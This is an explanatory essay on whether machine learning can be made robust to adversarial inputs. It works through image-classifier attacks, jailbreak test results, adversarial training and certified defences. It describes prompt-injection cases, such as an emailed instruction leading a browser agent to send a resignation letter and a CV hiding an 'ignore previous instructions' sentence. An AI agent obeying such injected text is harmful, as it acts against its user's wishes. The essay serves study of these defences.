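# Whether machine learning can be made robust to adversarial inputs before advanced AI arrives

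## What adversarial inputs are and what solving them would mean

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system behave wrongly, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it or an email containing instructions for the software that will read it. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters had this weakness, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks (NIST, 2025). NIST, the American standards institute, also counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences between 2021 and July 2024, but this work has not produced a general solution.

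Machine learning might become robust to adversarial inputs before advanced AI arrives, only with the help of advanced AI, or never. Advanced AI here means AI that can do much of skilled human work, including machine-learning research. Any answer depends on what it means to have "solved" the problem, and people in the field use that word in quite different ways.

### Two attacks, step by step

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe a much-reproduced attack on GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into classes. They took a photograph of a panda and computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. Then they moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. This change is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and no human viewer notices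 it. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon, as shown in a later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), which reprints the picture with its labels.

In symbols, the attacker replaces the image x with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the network's error, θ its parameters, y the correct label and ε the size of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can do so much harm by looking at a model that simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts the total by ε·m·n. Take 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01. Each input contributes a shift of only 0.00007, but all of them push the same way and the total moves by 10.5. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its pushes mostly cancel. Their hypothesis was that deep networks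 behave enough like this simple model to inherit the weakness.

The second attack targets an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent built in. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the user an email whose text directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its text as an instruction and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

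This is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. No real employee resigned this way. OpenAI found the exploit using an attacking model it had trained to search for such weaknesses, then used the exploit to harden the product. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the person typing, who wants help that the developers trained the model to refuse.

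### What the attacker knows and may change

The panda attack required knowledge of GoogLeNet's inner workings, while the email attack requires only an address once somebody has found the wording. A claim that a system is robust therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda photograph with one of a gibbon, and nobody would learn anything from the result.

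An attacker may want a model to make any mistake at all, or one particular mistake. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants detectors to classify it as harmless and has no interest in making them flag harmless programs.

A threat model usually limits the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. For images, this commonly means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A standard setting is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

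Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Hiding the model helps less than one might expect. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and then use that attack on the original.

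Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows how the defence works, and Carlini and colleagues ask machine learning researchers to do the same. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Some defences, for instance, scramble the gradients that the panda method follows. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks excellent, but the adversarial images all still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can find them by querying the model or optimising a different error function. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore classes any test of a fixed attack on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and as no evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence.

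Two measures recur. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when the attacker may alter each one within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that success rates from different threat models are not comparable. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries.

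These definitions fit language models badly. An altered picture of a panda must still look like a panda for the label "gibbon" to be wrong, which limits how much an attacker can change it. A request for weapon instructions has no such limit, because the model should not give a harmful answer to any input, however strange. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that "harmful" has no formal definition either. Success rates for jailbreaks are therefore less reliable than robust accuracy for images. Evaluators now commonly use another language model to judge the answers, but many such judges count every non-refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless, and an attack may fool the judge along with its target.

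### Average and worst case

Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images can differ greatly in how well they withstand attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 classifiers hardened against attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and 75.28% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard includes a classifier with 93.79% ordinary accuracy but only 0.26% robust accuracy.

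Ordinary accuracy is an average over images that nobody chose to fool the classifier. For robust accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every version of it within the budget, so one misclassified version among billions makes the image count as wrong. Nobody can check every version, so evaluators run strong attacks and report the share of images the classifier still gets right. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, and a better attack can lower it later.

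Running more ordinary tests does not close the gap. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all. That may well be good enough when failures occur only by chance. But an attacker deliberately looks for an input that causes a failure, then sends it as often as is useful.

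### Four meanings of "solved"

Most academic work has aimed for high accuracy against attacks that make only small changes to an input. This target is precise and anyone can check progress towards it, but it is narrow. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argue that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. In 2025, Rando and colleagues called the small-change problem a "toy" and judged it largely unsolved after more than a decade of effort.

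"Solved" in this sense should mean a score close to the human one rather than 100%, because some changes within the budget spoil the picture for people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and then showed people the attacked images that its best network had got wrong. The people also misclassified many of them.

A stricter standard is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated budget alters the output. Unlike a measured robustness score, a certificate remains valid when someone invents a better attack. But it covers only changes within that budget, and the unchanged answer may be wrong. Complete guarantees do exist for very small problems such as tic-tac-toe, where a program that searches every line of play has no weakness for an opponent to find. For widely used machine-learning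 methods, NIST finds no security proofs of the kind that much of modern cryptography relies on. OpenAI likewise writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

A business owner may settle for a weaker standard, that an attack costs more than it gains. An attack that succeeds with probability p, brings in G and costs C is worth making only if p·G is greater than C, so a defender can lower p or G, or raise C. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) accordingly counts computing effort among an attacker's capabilities, along with knowledge and the perturbation budget. People already accept this standard for ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would give a stranger full control, but finding one is beyond most attackers. OpenAI likewise expects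 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to keep raising the cost of exploiting it in Atlas.

On present evidence, the cost of an attack can be very low. Researchers whose work NIST cites found 100 adversarial web pages among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation. The cost test is also a poor guide to attackers who are not after money. A hostile state, for example, may spend far more to cause a blackout than any criminal could earn from one.

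The loosest standard comes from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, which counts the problem as solved if systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". FAR.AI intends this as a low bar. It would tolerate attackers permanently tricking AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. It would even tolerate attackers temporarily diverting most of a system's resources, provided that no lasting damage followed and the attackers eventually ran out of tricks. The definition's weakness is the word "cannot". A system that nobody has a reason to attack will cause no catastrophe through exploitation, but it is still as easy to fool as before, and someone could suddenly gain a reason to attack it.

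### One car, four verdicts

A toy case from FAR.AI shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose that training has left a self-driving car with a flawed reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and +3 for circling the block whenever it sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. An attacker who puts up the stickers can make the car go round and round. (The stickers are not fanciful. NIST describes an experiment in which black and white stickers on real signs defeated a road-sign classifier.)

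Even if the attack succeeds every time, the car's vision system could have excellent robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certificate to match, because stickers change a few pixels by a large amount and so fall outside that budget. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about malware, which doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. The cost test is inconclusive, because stickers are cheap but the attacker gains little more than amusement. The car passes FAR.AI's bar because the attack makes its passenger late but kills nobody.

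The car's passing depends on its surroundings as much as on the car itself. If every ambulance in a city had the same flaw, the delay would kill people, even though the model would be unchanged. FAR.AI's bar applies to a model together with everything that relies on it, whereas robust accuracy measures only the model. Engineers might therefore clear the bar without making any model harder to fool, by limiting what a fooled model can do. A system that clears it today may also fail once people give it more to do.

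### Two clocks

People keep giving machine-learning systems more to do, which makes "before advanced AI" an awkward deadline. The vulnerable period, during which important work depends on AI that attackers can still exploit, begins when people hand such work to these systems, whatever their quality. Its start depends on how far automation has spread through the economy rather than on how close advanced AI is. A country could be far into this period without having a single system able to do a researcher's job.

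Automation may spread well before advanced AI arrives, because most of it needs no general intelligence. In the second half of 2020, several American state agencies used a face-recognition service, ID.me, to check people who claimed unemployment benefit. According to NIST, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in those six months, some with masks and others with deepfakes. Prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past it, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. NIST observed that predictive systems of this older kind still made up most industrial applications in 2025.

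Commercial pressure works in the same direction. A buyer who tries out a product sees its average performance, but not a weakness that only an attacker would look for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies often put low cost and being first to market ahead of safety. Their example is Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors; two crashes killed 346 people. Firms also release products with weaknesses they admit. OpenAI was offering Atlas to users while calling prompt injection "an open challenge".

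Funding to fix vulnerabilities tends to arrive after they have caused damage. FAR.AI noted in 2023 that for the most part people were not yet losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities, and expected the incentive to fix them to grow as profitable but vulnerable systems went into use. But widespread deployment may not come before advanced AI. If AI research moves fast enough, advanced AI could exist in a few laboratories while hospitals and power companies are still running software they bought ten years earlier, and those institutions would then be less exposed when it arrived.

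If automation does come first, a solution could arrive before advanced AI and still be years too late for the systems already in use. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance of a solution before advanced AI. Replacing a model may be quick, but rebuilding the procedures that grew up around it is slower. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about three quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They point to the Internet, which began as an academic tool without security in mind and still has incomplete protections after decades of patches.

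## Three answers: before advanced AI, only with it, or never

### FAR.AI's estimates and a later change of mind

In March 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance of a solution before advanced AI arrives, a 45% chance of one only afterwards, and a 35% chance of no solution ever. These figures are the researchers' judgement and don't come from a model. They also depend on FAR.AI's low bar for what counts as solved, so under a stricter standard the chance of "never" should be higher than 35%.

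On these figures, there is an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives while attackers can still exploit it. In that case, the chance that the problem is solved later is 45 in 80, or about 56%.

Later writers have mostly taken a side without offering percentages. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, has changed his mind. He worked on robustness for a decade and thought the problem unsolvable for most of that time. In his 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, he called jailbreaks "still far from a solved problem". In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, he reported that universal jailbreaks reached a 100% success rate on leading models within a week of testing.

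By the second half of 2026 he had largely changed his mind, at least about one task. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he discussed the problem of language models giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns, and said "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

His reason is that more must go right for an attacker seeking help to build a weapon than for one trying to fool an image classifier. The classifier fails as soon as an invisible change flips its label. Someone building a weapon needs a model to interpret their requests correctly and keep giving useful answers for thousands of words while software monitors the conversation. Gleave adds that a jailbroken model's written reasoning usually spells out the harmful plan, so a monitor can catch it.

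FAR.AI had also just tried about 1,500 combinations of jailbreaks, most of them already public, on four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them. Hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each cost less than $300 to find. But the test left out adaptive attacks, and Gleave thinks a determined expert can still break the best models, though it would take weeks. He is much less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses. For example, writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's control of a computer, is not very different from writing an ordinary driver.

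So Gleave's revision affects only one part of FAR.AI's 2023 estimate. It makes an early solution to jailbreaks more plausible, if "solved" means that attacks take more resources than most attackers have. The outlook for image classifiers, game-playing programs and prompt injection stays about the same.

### Before advanced AI

The argument for an early solution is that someone may find an algorithm that makes systems much harder to fool, or robustness may improve gradually as systems become more capable. Either way, the solution would have to prevent only catastrophic failures, which is far easier than preventing every mistake. If there is enough time for either to happen, researchers will solve the problem before advanced AI arrives.

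It is hard to argue that a breakthrough will or won't happen. FAR.AI expects that researchers have already tried the easy ideas, but adds that "insights are hard to predict". A long run of failed defences is evidence mainly about similar ideas, and weaker evidence about ideas nobody has had yet. That is a reason to keep the probability of a breakthrough above zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing a number.

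As systems become more capable, they often become more robust too. For example, an image classifier is harder to fool if it is trained on a large, general collection of pictures before its main training. Many successful attacks also seem to exploit incompetence. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, struggles with positions that need careful counting. Perhaps today's systems are, as FAR.AI puts it, "only providing a facsimile of intelligence", and a system that really understood pictures or Go would not have these weaknesses.

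If today's systems only imitate intelligence, advanced AI is probably still decades away, which accounts for much of the extra time this argument relies on. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore can't use it. FAR.AI thought that on short timelines a solution in the next decade was unlikely, given how little progress researchers had made in the previous decade.

FAR.AI also mentions a route that requires no breakthrough or long wait. Making a system robust usually reduces its ordinary performance, a loss that FAR.AI calls a robustness tax. A developer could build a system more capable than the job requires and give up the extra capability for robustness. This could work wherever there is enough extra capability, but a competitor that doesn't make this trade will have the better product in every test that doesn't include an attacker.

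Stanislav Fort, a researcher who has built defences for image classifiers, makes a more hopeful case about vision. He argues that people can tell a cat from a car but cannot write down how they do it. Machines learn to do it from examples and match people almost perfectly, except on pictures an attacker chooses. Human vision doesn't have this weakness, so Fort reasons that a solution exists and that researchers can look to biology for ideas. He adds that the problem is small and that researchers have good benchmarks for it. He thinks that it is probably much easier than getting advanced AI to share human values, that work on values will have to solve it along the way, and that a serious effort could make progress on it quickly.

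Fort discounts most of the last decade's work because it went into adversarial training, which finds and corrects mistakes one at a time and can never finish because there are far too many possible mistakes. He proposed a design inspired by human vision, but other researchers later re-evaluated it and measured much lower robustness.

Researchers disagree about whether people are robust to adversarial inputs. FAR.AI suggests that people may have adversarial inputs that nobody has found, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Fort thinks that no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket, even if the attacker had full access to the person's brain. He grants that people who see an altered picture for only 40 to 60 milliseconds are somewhat prone to the same mistakes as machines. If FAR.AI is right, the best reason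 for thinking that robust vision is possible at all becomes much weaker.

The case for an early solution depends on how much time is left. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview from September 2025, Gleave suggested that fully autonomous AI able to outcompete people might not arrive until around 2040. That would leave about 15 years, longer than the field had existed in its modern form when FAR.AI made its estimates. But AI that automates much of machine-learning research could come well before AI that outcompetes people at everything, and an early solution would have to arrive before either of them.

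### Only with advanced AI

FAR.AI considered this the most likely answer. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Once a large share of the world economy depends on AI that attackers can exploit, fixing the weakness will be worth enormous sums.
2. AI that can do research will make each attempt at a fix cheaper.
3. Some design for a robust system exists which is hard to find but extremely hard to break once somebody has found it.
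4. So the money and the cheap research will eventually turn it up, and after that defenders will stay ahead.

FAR.AI imagines robustness attracting as much money as all of information security does today, or even as much as a country's defence budget, which would be orders of magnitude more than it gets now. A decade of academic work is small by comparison, and its failure would be weak evidence of what a much larger effort could do.

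Attackers, however, also benefit from money and automated research. An economy that runs on exploitable AI is a lucrative target, and tools that automate the search for defences can also search for attacks. FAR.AI concedes this. The argument therefore depends on step 3. If no design stays unbroken, more research on both sides only speeds up the contest. Researchers are starting to get evidence on how AI research assistants help each side, but it can't show whether such a design exists.

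### The cipher analogy

FAR.AI thinks that one might exist because of the history of cryptography. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, but mathematical methods spread only in the twentieth century, and for many decades no cipher could withstand serious codebreaking. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each read many of the other side's messages. More modern ciphers soon followed, but the early ones had problems too. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) appeared in 1975, and by 1999 codebreakers had broken it, largely because its key was too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001. Cryptographers have been trying to break it ever since and still believe it is secure in practice.

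The step from DES to AES is an example of a lasting win for defenders. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second could try them all in 20 hours. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and the same machine would need about ten billion billion years. Each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key but adds very little to the defender's work, so attackers can't catch up by buying faster machines.

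No one has found an equivalent of a cipher's key length for machine-learning systems, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone will. A cipher has an exact specification. Someone with the key must get the message back, and someone without it must learn nothing, so everyone can agree on whether an attack has worked. A language model is supposed to behave sensibly, but nobody has written down what that means for every possible input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that without a formal definition, they see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations".

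Cryptographers also get to choose the function they defend, so they can discard any candidate that looks weak and design another. The makers of an image classifier can't do this, because the classifier has to agree with human judgement about what is in the picture, and their only description of that judgement is a set of labelled examples.

Still, the missing specification can't be the only obstacle. Robustness to small changes in an image has an exact definition, which lets researchers measure progress, but they haven't achieved it either.

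The analogy holds up better in other respects. AES has not been proven unbreakable, but people trust it because 25 years of attacks have failed. People could come to trust a robust model in the same way, without a full theory of why it works. Parts of an agent's job can also be specified exactly. The rule "Never pay an account that the user has not approved" is as clear as anything in cryptography, and Rando and colleagues agree that an attack's success is often easy to measure when the attacker wants an agent to do something specific, such as send an email. But ordinary software outside the model can enforce rules of this kind, so a robust model is least necessary in these cases.

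Cryptography is also a single example, which FAR.AI picked because it turned out well for the defenders. Even there, getting from wartime codebreaking to AES took more than fifty years. If AI does the research, the wait might be much shorter, but people would still rely on exploitable systems in the meantime.

### Never

People who expect no solution can argue that attack and defence draw on the same advances, so neither gets a lasting lead. They can add that intelligence is no protection, since con artists often fool clever people, and that language models have a weakness of their own because they read instructions and data as a single stream of text. On this view, AI systems will remain exploitable however capable they become.

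FAR.AI would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell to the attacks of 2020. But it finds it very plausible that they would fall to attacks that people develop in the meantime, and writes that "a fixed offense-defense balance seems like a natural outside view". (An outside view is an estimate that starts from how similar contests usually go.)

OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser shows attack and defence improving together. The attacking model that found the resignation exploit is one of the company's leading language models, and OpenAI notes that as these get stronger, "the attacker naturally becomes more capable as well". But OpenAI does not conclude that the balance is fixed. It hopes to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else comes across them, because its attacking model can read reasoning that is hidden from outsiders and has a great deal of computing power. Attack and defence can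 improve at different speeds, so anyone who claims that the balance will stay fixed needs to explain why they would improve at the same speed.

Human gullibility is good evidence that human-level intelligence is not enough for robustness, as FAR.AI argues. People evolved among manipulators and are fairly good at spotting them, yet some cult members have lost their possessions, their liberty and even their lives to manipulators. This doesn't show that robustness is impossible. FAR.AI would not be surprised, for instance, to see a poker program whose losses to any opponent stay within a fixed limit, even though great human players can lose badly on some nights.

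### Instructions and data in one stream

The argument about language models is the most specific of the three, and it has official backing in Britain. On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a website's form, the website inserts it into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as if the website's owner had written it.

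Engineers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and outside material as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and all it does is predict the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as data rather than as an instruction.

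Developers have tried to prevent prompt injection by training models to prioritize the real instructions, marking outside text as data, and detecting attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. He writes that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

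Two weeks later, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It added that an agent may meet hostile instructions almost anywhere, including in calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts, and that it expects to work on the problem for years. The admission is more believable because it is awkward for a company to make about a product it has already released. It also helps OpenAI, since customers who have heard it will be less surprised by the next attack.

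Both statements are hedged, and David C's reasoning applies to current language models. Someone may yet build a useful model that takes in instructions and data through separate channels. Even that might not solve the problem, because people want agents to act on what they read. A user who tells an agent to "sort out whatever this email asks for" has deliberately turned the email into instructions. The agent then needs good sense to judge which of the sender's requests the user would approve of, and separate channels can't provide that.

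The answer "never" assumes that the balance between attack and defence will stay fixed. Evidence about people and current language models makes "not soon" quite likely, but it can't rule out that some future design will be robust.

### Another decade without progress

Rando and colleagues' arguments support the view that there will be no solution, although they don't predict that themselves. They retitled the 2026 version of their paper to say that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress", and they warn that the field may waste another decade. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

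They call the problem "harder to solve" for text because defenders can't generate the worst cases themselves. Against an image classifier, an attacker can follow the gradient to something close to the worst possible input, and defenders can use the same method to train against strong attacks and measure how well they are doing. Text comes in separate units that cannot change by a tiny amount, and "be harmful" is not a quantity anyone can differentiate. Automated searches therefore do little better than random guessing, and the best attacks come from people who use role-play, long conversations and the tricks of con artists. Defenders therefore train on the attacks they already know about.

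This part of the argument may be becoming outdated. OpenAI reports that its attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. But Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that expert guidance still produced more universal jailbreaks than random combination did, and that the experts' jailbreaks worked on a wider range of subjects.

Evaluating a defence is also harder. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a fair test has to measure usefulness across everything people do with language models. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so when an attack that worked last month fails today, it may have been tried on a different model.

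Rando and colleagues set out the best objections to their own view. One is that jailbreaks might be easier to stop than attacks on image classifiers. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat, whereas a language model never has to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split the request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but say it mostly reflects fewer failures in ordinary cases, and that most models will still produce harmful answers under attack.

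Gleave's change of mind can nearly be reconciled with this. FAR.AI tested a fixed set of jailbreaks, and a model that resists those can still fail against an attacker who adapts. Rando and colleagues give little weight to how much effort a successful attack takes. If breaking a model used to take an afternoon and now takes an expert several weeks, most people who want to misuse it won't be able to, even though its worst-case behavior is no better.

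### Never secure, and still in use

A simple reply is that ordinary software has never been fully secure either, yet the world depends on it. Banks likewise employ clerks whom fraudsters can fool and expect to lose some money to fraud every year, but they stay in business. Colleagues fall for scams too, and OpenAI says it wants users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

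The history of SQL injection is encouraging in this respect. According to David C, the attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had any protection. A decade of breaches led to better tools and safer default settings, and the attack is now rare. He expects a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection if developers make the same mistake. Unlike web developers, however, developers of agents have no complete fix to adopt.

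Software and machine learning also differ in how hard it is to find a weakness and how well a repair lasts. Finding a serious flaw in a major operating system takes rare skill, whereas FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that exploiting machine-learning systems was "often alarmingly easy". Correcting a faulty line of code removes that fault, but attackers can get past a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" by using any of countless other wordings.

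The comparison with fraud also has a weakness, because people vary in ways that copies of a model don't. Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of falling for a new scam. About ten will fall for it, and the bank can absorb the loss. If the bank instead uses 1,000 copies of one model that all respond alike, and the scam has a 1% chance of working on that model, the average loss is the same, but there is a 1% chance that the scam fools all 1,000 copies at once. Real copies see different conversations and don't respond in perfect unison, so the actual risk lies somewhere in between. A bank can insure itself against the clerks' mistakes much more easily than against the copies' mistakes.

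The reply therefore works when losses are small, independent and reversible, as they probably are in most business uses of AI, but it is a weak argument for letting a language model run a power station.

### Where the answers part

People who give different answers disagree less about the facts so far than about what to infer from them. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed defences quickly turned out to have faulty or incomplete evaluations. Four years later, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial job that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. People who expect no solution infer that defences will keep failing. Those who expect a solution only with advanced AI attribute the failures to a small and underfunded research effort, while those who expect one sooner point to recent results on jailbreaks. A defence that survived several years of well-funded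 adaptive attacks would do more to settle the disagreement than any argument.

The effect of scale is easier to measure. FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and ordinary capability rise as developers use more computing power and data. If robustness rises faster, the gap between them closes, and an early solution may need no new idea. If the two rise at the same rate, the gap stays the same. If robustness rises more slowly, each new generation of systems will be more vulnerable relative to the tasks people give it.

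Robustness may also have limits in principle. FAR.AI cites theory and experiments in which accuracy and robustness trade off, as well as work in which making a system better at resisting one kind of attack makes it worse at resisting another. If such trade-offs hold for every possible system, the most capable AI at any moment may also be among the easiest to exploit, and waiting for better AI won't help. Further research might overcome the trade-offs if they are specific to present methods.

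If robustness is achievable only with advanced AI, much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from automated research. Defenders can inspect their own models and start work before release, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness and can choose when to use it. Even a temporary lead matters, because attackers who are a year ahead might do their damage before anyone finds a robust design, while defenders who are a year ahead when someone finds one might keep their lead permanently.

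Finally, it may not matter so much whether models become robust. In 2023, FAR.AI was more excited about methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable, partly because far fewer people were working on them. David C likewise tells developers to concentrate on ordinary software that limits what a fooled model can do, rather than on keeping hostile text away from it. An agent without permission to send email can't send a resignation on anyone's behalf, however cleverly an attacker words the message. But this restriction also blocks useful tasks, such as sending an out-of-office reply, and the more people want agents to do, the more they will need a model that is hard to fool.

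## What defences for image classifiers have achieved since 2013

Making image classifiers robust to small changes in their input images is probably the most studied problem in adversarial machine learning. Adversarial training and certified methods such as randomized smoothing have survived years of attacks. Most other published defences failed once someone attacked them carefully.

### Adversarial training

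Adversarial training means training a network on attacks against itself. Early versions used the one-step attack from the panda example. Networks learned to handle the few changes that this attack produces, but they still failed against attacks that took several steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a stronger attack and wrote down the goal as

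min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε.

As before, J is the network's error, θ its parameters, x an image and y the correct label. The change to the image is δ, and E means the average over all images. In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the change that causes the largest error, and in the outer part (min), the developer chooses parameters that keep that error small. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no change within the budget would fool the network, however an attacker found it.

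In practice, training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the error, and move every value by 2/255 in that direction. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, pull it back to the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Keep the correct labels, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error on the altered images.
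4. Go on to the next batch and search again from the start, because the network has changed and the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones.

The method takes more computation than standard training because each of the seven searches requires a forward and backward pass through the network. An update therefore needs about eight such passes instead of one.

The inner search might also miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The searches found different changes, but all caused nearly the same error. The team conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, and this has held up well so far. Their classifier got 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images right under their own strongest attack, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under its stronger standard attacks.

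The same network's accuracy on ordinary images was 95.2% after ordinary training but only 87.3% after adversarial training. On handwritten digits, where the method worked much better, robustness dropped sharply when the attacker could change images slightly more than in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the same limits nine years later: adversarial training scales poorly with model size, reduces ordinary accuracy and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

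In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and expected further work along the same lines to produce robust networks for CIFAR-10.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides certified robustness, a guarantee that holds even against better attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around any existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so a small deliberate change has little effect on how often each answer comes up.

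The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Suppose the original classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

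The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. When an attacker changes the image, all the noisy copies shift in the same direction. This does the most harm if the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In the example, a shift of 1.16 is 2.33 standard deviations, just enough to cut the leading answer's share of the votes from 99% to 50%. After any shorter shift, the leading answer still has a majority. Since the proof assumes nothing else about the original classifier, it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

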